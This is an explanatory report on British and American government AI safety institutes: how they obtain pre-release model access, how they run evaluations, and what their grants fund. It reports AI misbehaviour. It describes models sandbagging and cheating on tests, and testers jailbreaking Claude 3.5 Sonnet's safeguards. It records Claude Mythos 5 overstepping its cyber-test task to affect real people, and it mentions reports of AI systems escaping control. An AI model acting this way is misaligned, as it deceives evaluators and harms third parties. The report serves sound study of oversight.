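# Government AI safety institutes as convenors and funders of external evaluators

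## What are government AI safety institutes, and how can a body without legal powers steer others?

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence models, study the harm those models could do, and try to improve how others test them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and several other governments followed. Most of these institutes cannot compel companies to do anything. Developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, voluntarily let institutes examine models before release, and they can stop doing so. The institutes also pay, equip and advise outside organisations that run their own tests. How far a public body can influence an industry in these ways is still an open question.

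### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grew in 2023 out of a taskforce that the British government had set up earlier that year. It is a directorate, or division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* lists the risks Kyle had in mind as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Adam Beaumont, the institute's director, welcomed the narrower remit. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the institute's staff had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models by the end of that year. The AI Security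 Institute says it has over 100 technical staff, some of whom held senior positions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies whose models it tests.

The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory within the Department of Commerce. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SSTI, a nonprofit that follows American science policy, reported that the department also changed the centre's priorities, making it industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. By October 2026 the centre had a new name, which NIST uses as the title of its list of the centre's tasks, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super Intelligence" is President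 Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

That list shows how much the remit has changed. CAISI still evaluates models for risks to national security, but only "demonstrable" ones, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American AI systems with those of adversaries and looks for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models. Because it also represents the United States abroad in opposing regulation that the administration considers burdensome, it is not neutral on whether AI needs more laws.

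CAISI's authority comes from the executive branch. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment notice from December 2025, traces its role to a designation by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and to seventeen assignments in the administration's AI Action Plan. A later secretary can change that designation, as the changes to the body's name and purpose since 2023 show.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November. The story adds that CAISI had no permanent leader and had begun reporting informally to the White House. It calls CAISI an independent division of the Commerce Department, which seems imprecise because NIST places the centre inside NIST, and the story itself says NIST's head was also CAISI's acting director.

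One-eighth implies a British budget of around $80 million a year, or very roughly £60 million. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards. The sentence announcing this money doesn't say how many years it covers, although the same document gives a yearly figure for studying AI's effect on jobs, so AISI's new annual budget can't be worked out from the £120 million alone. Spread over four years, the money would add £30 million a year, raising AISI's current budget by about half. Even over ten years it would add £12 million a year, which is more than CAISI's entire allocation.

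### Institutes elsewhere

Other governments' institutes are built differently, and several do little testing themselves. The table lists the main work each government set up its institute to do.

| Institute | Where it sits | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (2024) | Federal industry ministry | Funds outside research, largely through CIFAR, a research charity |
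| Japan AI Safety Institute (2024) | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body | Convenes ministries and agencies; publishes guides to testing |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute (2024) | Nanyang Technological University | Researches and tests; convenes joint testing with other institutes |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute (2024) | A state electronics research institute | Tests; convenes companies and universities in a consortium |
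| France's INESIA (2025) | No separate legal body; the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it | Convenes existing state laboratories, which do the testing |

Many of these bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network originally had "safety" in its name but has since dropped it, as have the British and American institutes.

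### What an institute cannot do

AISI and CAISI cannot demand that a developer hand over a model. They also cannot block or delay a release, order a company to change its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts), or fine anyone. The British government said at the launch in 2023 that its institute would not be a regulator. In the United States, CAISI's task list provides for "voluntary agreements" with developers and evaluators and for "voluntary standards", and according to the recruitment notice, companies work with the centre "on a voluntary basis".

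There are some exceptions, or near-exceptions.

The clearest exception is the European Union's AI Office, which belongs to the same international network as the safety institutes but is also a regulator. The EU's AI Act lets it require information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models, and propose fines for the European Commission to impose. South Korea's AI law gives the Korean institute a legal basis, but the science ministry holds the power to issue corrective orders and fines.

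An institute also doesn't need permission to test a model that is already public. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. A developer's consent matters most before release and for versions of a model that are never made public. Finally, when an institute pays for work, it can enforce the terms of payment, which gives it some hard power over recipients but not over developers that don't take its money.

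All this concerns the institutes and not the states behind them. A legislature can pass a law next year, and developers know it.

### Model evaluations and the people who run them

Most of the institutes' work depends on model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator starts with a question, such as whether a model could help an unskilled person break into a company's network. They then build tasks that approximate the question, such as breaking into practice networks with known flaws, and set a rule for scoring success. Finally, they give the model instructions and software tools, run it on the tasks many times, and compare its scores with those of other models or people.

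Using similar cyber tests, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this gap to estimate how long they have before a dangerous ability becomes freely downloadable.

Other evaluations involve human participants. In an uplift study, some participants get an AI model and others get only ordinary resources, and researchers measure how much better the first group does. A persuasion study by AISI had more than 76,000 participants. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get past the safeguards. Beaumont reports that AISI and the security company Grey Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in one such exercise on AI agents.

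A test score can misstate a model's ability. It may be too low because the evaluator gave the model poor tools, or because the model was sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability during a test. It may also be too high because the model cheated, for example by finding the answer file. Different evaluators can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, and much of the argument over testing is about whose methods deserve trust. A body without legal powers can try to influence those methods. CAISI was doing this for uplift studies when it asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft appeared on 24 November, sixteen days after the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, so the centre was still publishing some work.

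An external evaluator is an organisation or researcher that tests AI models from outside both the developer and the institute. Some are nonprofits, such as METR in California, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Others are companies, such as Grey Swan, or university groups. Most of them need a developer's permission to access a model before its public release, and the developer can generally choose which evaluators to let in.

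Money is part of the reason a government would work through such people instead of hiring its own, especially at $10 million a year. The political science paper *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl, 2015) lists other reasons why governments of all kinds use third parties: expertise, agenda-setting, credible commitment, access to the people the government wants to influence, monitoring, settling disputes, and legitimacy.

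Expertise, access and legitimacy are the advantages of outside bodies that apply most readily to AI testing. A ministry will rarely employ enough virologists and professional hackers to cover every danger. An evaluator may already have a working relationship with a developer that a new government office lacks. A finding may carry more weight when it comes from a body that answers to neither the company nor the state. Abbott and colleagues observe that states accept help more readily from an independent financial institution than from a former colonial power. By the same reasoning, a developer might give access to a foreign nonprofit sooner than to a foreign government, though this is an extrapolation they did not test.

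### Orchestration

The same four scholars call this way of governing orchestration. *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) offers it as an explanation of how bodies such as the World Health Organization get anything done when they have little money and almost no power over states. The book's closing chapter, *Orchestrating global governance* (2015), describes orchestration as one actor, the orchestrator, enlisting the voluntary help of a second, the intermediary, to govern a third, the target.

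Two features set orchestration apart from other ways of governing. It is indirect, because the orchestrator works through somebody else, and it is soft, because the orchestrator cannot command that somebody. The book's opening chapter, *Orchestration* (2015), crosses these two features to get four modes:

| | Acts on the target directly | Acts through a third party |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard control** | Hierarchy, including most regulation | Delegation |
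| **Soft control** | Collaboration | Orchestration |

In hierarchy, the state orders the target to do something and punishes refusal. In delegation, a principal gives an agent authority to act on its behalf, pays it, monitors it, and can take the authority back. An orchestrator has no such authority, so it has to find an intermediary, an organisation that already shares roughly the same goals, and offer it support. That support may be material, such as money, staff or computing power, or ideational, such as guidance, formal approval or political endorsement. The orchestrator can steer the intermediary to some extent by attaching conditions to its help and taking the lead in defining the problem, but it cannot force the intermediary to return if it walks away.

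The two indirect modes fail in different ways. A principal hires for ability and worries about slacking, whereas an orchestrator has to choose partners who share its goals, and they may lack the ability to do the job. Abbott and colleagues give the example of postwar Kosovo, where foreign donors wanted local groups to promote reconciliation between ethnic communities. The groups most eager to help were multi-ethnic ones that refused to take sides, and both sides despised them for it.

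In practice, the line between delegation and orchestration blurs. Governments formally delegate to arms manufacturers through binding contracts, but they rarely cancel those contracts, however late or expensive the weapons, because there is hardly anyone else to buy from. They end up having to coax the supplier instead. Few organisations can run a serious evaluation of, say, biological risk from AI, so an institute may likewise have less power over an evaluator than their contract suggests.

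### One institute, one nonprofit, one developer

Suppose an institute wants developers to check whether their models could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. It finds a nonprofit that shares this worry and employs biologists. The institute gives the nonprofit a grant, computing time, testing software and an introduction to government scientists who know which laboratory steps are hard. The nonprofit builds an evaluation and offers to run it on a developer's next model. The developer accepts, the results are worse than it expected, and it strengthens its safeguards before release. Here the institute is the orchestrator, the nonprofit is the intermediary and the developer is the target.

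The institute in this story needed both the nonprofit and the developer to cooperate, and neither was obliged to. The nonprofit could have declined the grant. The developer could have refused to work with the nonprofit, or accepted its results and released the model unchanged. The institute can put pressure on the nonprofit by withholding the next grant, but it has no more influence over the developer than the nonprofit does.

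Small changes to the case would put it in a different category. If the institute writes a contract that specifies the test, pays on delivery and can bring in a competitor when the work is poor, it is delegating. If a law requires the developer to submit to the test, the arrangement is regulation. If the institute's own staff test the model under an agreement with the developer, it is direct collaboration, because there is no intermediary.

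Much of what AISI and CAISI do is collaboration in this sense. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which CAISI evaluates models before release, and reported more than 40 evaluations completed by then. CAISI works with these companies directly, without a third party, so orchestration theory explains little about the agreements. The theory applies to the grants, shared methods and partnerships with evaluators, where the institute is trying to change what others do.

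### When to expect it

The book's opening chapter proposes six hypotheses about when orchestration occurs. They mainly concern international organisations, and at least one, about disagreement among member states, has no close counterpart in a ministry. But Abbott and colleagues also draw on domestic cases in their article, and several of their conditions describe the AI institutes fairly well.

Governors orchestrate when they have little capacity for hard control. They do so when many other players could veto a formal grant of authority, because soft support attracts less notice and seldom needs advance approval. An institute, for example, can award a grant or publish a testing guide without asking a legislature for new powers. Governors also orchestrate when the work depends on the third party's independence. States accept nuclear inspectors only as long as no single government seems to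 control them, and something similar holds for an evaluator whose verdict is supposed to reassure the public.

A body's standing in its field also affects its ability to steer others. *WHO orchestrates?*, a study of the World Health Organization, found that being the focal organisation in a field, the one others naturally turn to, is critical for recruiting new intermediaries. Naming CAISI as industry's primary point of contact gave it no power over anyone, but may have given it some of this standing. AISI's claim to be the first state-backed organisation of its kind suggests a similar advantage.

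Suitable intermediaries also have to exist, and the orchestrator has to be able to tell which ones share its aims. In the theory, the intermediary leans towards the orchestrator, but an external AI evaluator has reason to please both the institute, which may pay for its work, and the developer, which controls its access to models. Abbott and colleagues warn that orchestration tends to fail when intermediaries must risk heavy losses on the orchestrator's behalf, and an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result risks losing access to that company's next model. Support can also make intermediaries less dependent on the orchestrator. European governments helped their banks grow into national champions in the 1990s and 2000s, and many of the banks, now less reliant on those governments, later lobbied to move their supervision to the European level. A nonprofit that has built its expertise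 on public grants could likewise find that developers pay better.

The more a government cares about a goal, the more willing it is to accept the drawbacks of hard control instead of relying on orchestration. Public alarm about AI grew sharply during 2026, so on this theory governments should be moving towards contracts and commands. That had not happened in the United States by November. After reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, according to ABC News.

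How harshly to judge the institutes depends on the alternative. Orchestration can become whitewashing, in which a government points to willing partners and busy programmes while nothing changes for the target. But Abbott and colleagues argue that, unless delegation is a real option, the fair comparison is with no governance, and that by this standard even fairly ineffective orchestration may be the best mode available. The argument is sound within limits, but it also suits a government that could legislate and prefers not to. An international organisation usually cannot give itself powers over states, whereas Britain and the United States could give their institutes powers over developers, so their lack of hard control is partly a choice.

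## How do institutes get access to AI models before release?

UK AISI and CAISI get early access to models through voluntary agreements with individual developers. The practice goes back to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where leading developers and several governments agreed to test new models to help manage their risks. They left open practical questions such as how early an institute would see a model and in what form. By February 2024, UK AISI had reported that it had begun testing advanced systems before release.

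UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an April 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes to test models jointly and share access to them. That summer, UK AISI tested a near-final version of Anthropic's first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the American institute.

CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. After the change of administration, it renegotiated them to reflect President Trump's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers federal technology. NIST attributes the changes to the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, but doesn't say which clauses changed. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 brought the total to at least five developers.

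UK AISI has sometimes had access to models before signing a formal agreement. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, but its *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* refers to two years of earlier collaboration, including model testing. Its work with OpenAI and Anthropic is also voluntary, according to the subtitle of its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. A signed agreement therefore seems neither necessary for access nor, as events in September 2026 showed, sufficient.

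### What the published terms contain

The fullest public text is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), signed by Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive. Its provision on access is that Google DeepMind will provide AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum doesn't define "priority" or specify how long before release AISI should get a model or whether the company will remove safeguards. It runs for 36 months, is not legally binding and commits neither side to spending money.

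AISI's access is one item in a wider deal between Google and AISI's parent department. Most of the memorandum concerns other things, including a possible "Gemini for Government" service and early use of Google's scientific tools by British researchers. Under its terms, taking part will neither help nor hurt Google in bidding for public contracts. The memorandum also allows separate binding agreements, and testing an unreleased model would presumably require one, at least on confidentiality.

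AISI's research memorandum, announced at the same time, covers joint work rather than testing. William Isaac, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2025) that it created "a separate kind of relationship" from the company's other dealings with AISI. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) describe its focus as foundational research on security and safety.

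Less is public about the agreements Microsoft signed with both institutes in May 2026. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation* mentions joint work to test the company's most advanced models and assess their safeguards. Microsoft will also develop shared datasets and procedures with CAISI for probing how models fail. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* is a few sentences about research on testing methods, safeguards and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. Neither Microsoft nor UK AISI promises there that the institute will see a particular model before release.

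CAISI has published a summary of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before and after release, allow work in classified settings, and can be adapted as the technology changes. The summary omits the terms that would matter most in a dispute: how much notice a developer must give, how long access lasts, who decides what to publish, and what happens if the government thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

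In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the text.

### A pre-deployment test, step by step

None of the published terms sets a minimum notice period, and UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, warns that outside testers often face time pressure because release is imminent. To deal with this, AISI designs its experiments, has research directors and external advisers review them, and drafts the report of results before it uses the model. The draft sets out the tasks, the scoring rules and the kinds of headline claim the results could support. AISI likens this to preregistration, in which scientists commit to a method before they see the data. It also gives each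 company and each exercise a code name, and shares the details only with named staff who need them.

AISI wants developers to provide the version of the model that the public will use and also a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It asks to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). It also wants to talk to the engineers who know the model best and to see the company's own test results. All of this helps testers find out what the model can do, including what it would normally refuse to do. If a model refuses to write code for a cyberattack, testers learn that a safeguard worked on that occasion, but they don't learn whether the model could have written the code, which matters because someone may later find a way round the safeguard.

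Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 ran in a 2026 AISI cyber test without the cyber safeguards the company puts on its general-release models. Access still varies between companies. In one set of tests covering GPT-5 and several Claude models, AISI could read the Claude models' full chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) but not GPT-5's.

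AISI also has to protect its tests. A test loses much of its value if the developer can record the questions and train a model on them, so AISI seeks guarantees that companies won't log its work. It has to tell companies enough for their engineers to trust the results and fix problems, without revealing its whole method. In 2024 it was still working out how much to tell them, and how to disclose findings that bore on national security.

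The joint test of OpenAI's o1, a model released on 5 December 2024, shows how staff test a model once they have access. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes then called themselves, say that staff first tried early versions of the tests on practice tasks and read the results for faults that might be holding the model back. They adjusted the instructions and software, then ran the full set of tests. Some faults remained, so they returned to the practice tasks, made more repairs, ran the full set again and reported the second set of results.

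These repairs mattered because the early version of o1 made mistakes in using software tools and formatting its output. Without the repairs, the institutes would partly have been measuring those mistakes instead of the model's skill at tasks such as hacking. A user with months to spare would find more workarounds like these.

In the American half of the cyber testing, o1 attempted 40 hacking puzzles from public competitions, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 100 messages per attempt. It solved 45% of the puzzles at least once, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. The gap in average success rate per attempt was narrower, at 35% to 30%.

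The institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release. They said nobody should read the results as showing whether the model was safe or suitable to release. OpenAI was free to decide what to do about the findings.

The institutes published their results on 18 December, thirteen days after o1's release. The *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI's own safety report, had disclosed that the institutes tested the model but not what they found. AISI did not publish its biology results with the rest.

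The published figures for o1 differ between the institutes' summary and their technical report. The summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, reports that o1 solved 36% of AISI's "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks, compared with 46% for the best comparison model. The technical report gives 46% for both models. The two documents may count attempts differently, but anyone who read only the summary would think o1 was the weaker model on these tasks.

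### How long testing takes

In an October 2024 account, AISI sorted tests into three tiers. The approach was a pilot, and AISI described the tiers as a work in progress and an ideal it was moving towards.

| Tier in AISI's 2024 pilot | What testers do | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Run automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting |
| 2, standard | Tailor the set-up to the model, devise new attacks on its safeguards, use some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
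| 3, elevated | Use full expert red-teaming and sometimes uplift studies | Several weeks |

A worrying or surprising result at one tier triggers the next. If "several weeks" means at least three, testing a model through all three tiers in sequence would take five weeks or more, and its developer would have to hand over a near-final version that long before release. To avoid this, AISI was considering doing most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to the one the company planned to release. It acknowledged that nobody had settled how similar the proxy needed to be.

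It is unclear how the 2024 joint tests compared with this timetable, because the institutes say only that they had access to o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a "limited period". They wrote that more time and resources could have widened the findings for both models. They also spent far less on running o1 than it would have cost to pay people to do the same tasks, which is another reason the scores may understate what the model could do.

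The Claude test covered safeguards as well as abilities. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, using publicly available jailbreaks (inputs designed to defeat safeguards). British testers, who also had their own jailbreaks, could do so routinely. The institutes gave Anthropic the findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024 and published them four weeks after the release. They noted that other companies' models had the same weakness and that built-in safeguards aren't a developer's only protection against misuse.

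Tests have since become longer and more demanding. In the American cyber tests of o1, each attempt ended after 100 messages. By July 2026 the institutes were letting models process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) in a single attempt to break into a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears. A short period of access is probably a bigger handicap now than it was in 2024, unless the institutes' computing budgets have grown enough to make up for it.

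AISI used to give models internet access as standard in its cyber tests. In 9 of 43 runs of one hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this in August 2026 and no longer provides internet access as standard in these tests. Removing a model's safeguards makes a test more informative, but it also makes the laboratory's own security more important. Published accounts of recent tests focus on set-ups and scores, so the 2024 pilot is still useful for understanding how AISI planned its time, but it is a weaker guide to how long AISI gets with a model today.

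### Kimi K3 and models that need no permission

Institutes need no access agreement to test a model that is open to anybody, such as Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July. They mention no agreement with Moonshot and don't explain how they got access to the model.

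On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average and finished it in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, while the strongest models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

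The institutes tested Kimi K3 on someone else's computers. Because of how it was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests, and their overall estimate of its ability rests on a single benchmark. They had tested the American models with safeguards switched off, in a form unavailable to ordinary users. The difference gives some idea of what testers gain when a developer cooperates.

Published weights remove most of these obstacles. With the weights, an institute can run a model on its own machines for as long as it likes, retrain it, and remove its safeguards without the company watching or objecting. UK AISI had planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 as on other open-weight models once the weights were out, and Moonshot later released them, according to TechInformed. CAISI had already assessed two earlier Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1.

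An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but if it waits for the public release, it gets the weights at the same time as everyone else, including criminals. The developer can't recall the weights if the test results are alarming.

### Whether outside evaluators get in too

As far as the published terms show, institutes obtain early access for themselves and for other parts of government. The British memorandum names AISI as the recipient of Google DeepMind's models and does not mention contractors or passing access to anyone else. CAISI's agreements allow evaluators "from across government" to take part. Many of these evaluators advise CAISI through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security specialists from different agencies. In the o1 test, the American institute drew on experts from the National Security Agency and the National Institutes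 of Health, among others. The April 2024 agreement extended sharing to a second government but not to private evaluators.

Unpublished terms may let outside evaluators use an institute's access. AISI has run security exercises with companies such as Gray Swan, and a contractor hired to attack an unreleased model needs some way to access it. But nothing public gives outside evaluators a right to use an institute's access or requires an institute to request access for them.

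Outside evaluators have had to arrange access themselves. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records the institutes' joint test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a separate assessment that Anthropic arranged directly with METR. Developers still decide who gets early access, which limits how far an institute can coordinate outside evaluations. If a developer turns away a well-funded evaluator, the evaluator can still study the model after release and read whatever the institutes choose to publish.

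### When access stops

In September 2026 Anthropic left AISI out of testing of its new model, Mythos 5.1. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that Washington would become the only place where governments reviewed advanced models.

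The American government was at least partly the cause. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the United States had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said the United States should test first "because they're American companies", and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

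Anthropic's public explanation was consistent with this. The company had limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations, and wrote that it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. On this evidence, "refusal" is a slightly misleading word. Anthropic may have been willing to give AISI access but unwilling to defy its own government over a voluntary arrangement with another one. The US government could also do more than make requests. Earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg, it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

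The number of models AISI missed is less clear. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted a second refusal by Anthropic within a month, whereas Stan's account names only Mythos 5.1. Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, leaving American developers free to share unreleased models with AISI. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, presents the reversal as a sign of a softer attitude to international work on AI safety. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters.

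The reversal left the companies free to cooperate again but gave AISI no right to see their models. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) consider the institute highly effective but say its way of working is under threat because it depends on developers' goodwill. The September episode suggests that it also depends on the US government's goodwill. This dependence matters more to AISI than to CAISI because the companies whose models AISI most needs to see before release are largely American.

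## What have the institutes' research grants paid for?

AISI has run three grant programmes for outside research, which it can fund without developers' consent. About three-quarters of the money on offer was for research on alignment (building AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control), and much less was for evaluation.

### The three programmes

AISI announced the first programme, Systemic Safety Grants, at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The grants funded research on what could go wrong as hospitals, banks, transport and other services come to rely on AI. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20. At up to £200,000 each, the 20 grants would cost at most £4 million, which matches the first-phase budget given by Granted AI, a funding directory.

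The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025. It was worth £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Business Wales, a government advice service, lists the fund's four subjects as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Control means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its users. Depending on the size of the grants, the fund could have supported between 25 and 100 projects. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* sets out the terms but does not list the recipients.

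Applications to the Challenge Fund closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site. Two days earlier, AISI had opened the much larger Alignment Project, and it encouraged unsuccessful applicants to the first two programmes to apply.

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
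| Money | About £4 million in the first phase | £5 million | £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026 |
| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million, occasionally more |
| Applications | Over 300 | No figure given | Over 800 |
| Projects funded | 20 | No figure given | 60 |

The Alignment Project received "800+" applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an acceptance rate of at most 7.5%. About one in eight applications reached the shortlist, and three in five of those received a grant.

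A shortage of money may have limited the number of awards. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, wrote in November 2025 that about 100 applications were very promising and that the programme was £13–17 million short. Irving (2025) asked for new funders, who had added £12 million by February, close to the lower figure. Yet AISI funded only 60 projects. By Irving's figures, the average project would have cost about £300,000, whereas £27 million spread over 60 projects is £450,000 each. Perhaps AISI favoured the more expensive proposals, or the £27 million includes computing credits that Irving left out.

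### Who paid for the Alignment Project

Four companies that train AI models helped to pay for the programme. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), were among the first backers. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total and nearly half of the new money. If the AWS credits count towards the total, OpenAI and Amazon supplied up to 39% of it.

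The announcements don't include the amounts contributed by Anthropic, Microsoft or AISI itself, so the taxpayer's share is unclear. The other backers include the Australian and Canadian safety institutes, two British research agencies, and several charities and investment funds. Whether developers' money compromises AISI is part of the wider question of its independence.

The £27 million works more like a set of coordinated budgets than a single fund. Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder may score applications by its own criteria. CIFAR, the Canadian research charity, committed $1 million to four Canadian projects, each receiving up to $165,000 a year (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Researchers at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, lead two of the four, and Amii (2026) says the money comes through the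 Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's research programme. Canada's contribution therefore seems to have gone to Canadian researchers.

### How a grant steers research

The AI Security Institute (AISI) starts by publishing the problems it wants people to work on. *Our priority research areas* sets out two broad questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. AISI divides these into narrower questions for particular disciplines, so an economist, for example, can go straight to the relevant ones. Researchers may propose other topics, but the list gives people new to alignment a reason to begin with AISI's view of the problem.

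AISI's staff have more direct influence during selection. Under the Alignment Project's rules, staff members called research sponsors review the first-stage applications, which include a project outline of up to 500 words. AISI scheduled a week for this review before it knew that more than 800 applications would arrive. Each shortlisted applicant then works for three or four weeks with a sponsor, who advises on the project's scope, methods, risks and budget. The Challenge Fund used the same two stages, with about two weeks for this joint work.

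Sponsors don't sit on the panel that assesses the full applications. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says this is to avoid "advocacy bias". The rule is sensible, but by that stage sponsors have already influenced which proposals the panel sees and what is in them.

The field is small enough that advisers and grant recipients can overlap. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received a grant to develop an AI system whose reasoning is easier to inspect. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which guides the programme's direction. Separate reviewers assess proposals, and AISI's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest. AISI's announcement of the grant doesn't mention Bengio's seat on the board.

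AISI pays grants monthly in arrears, once the recipient has reported on agreed milestones. The sponsor typically holds a monthly call with the team. If a project can't be finished, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. Payment in arrears protects public money, but it is presumably harder on a small nonprofit than on a university with reserves. AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

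Recipients own what they develop, but they must give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence to use it. The funders settle any limits on publication case by case. Companies may be offered venture capital instead of a grant, in exchange for a share of the business.

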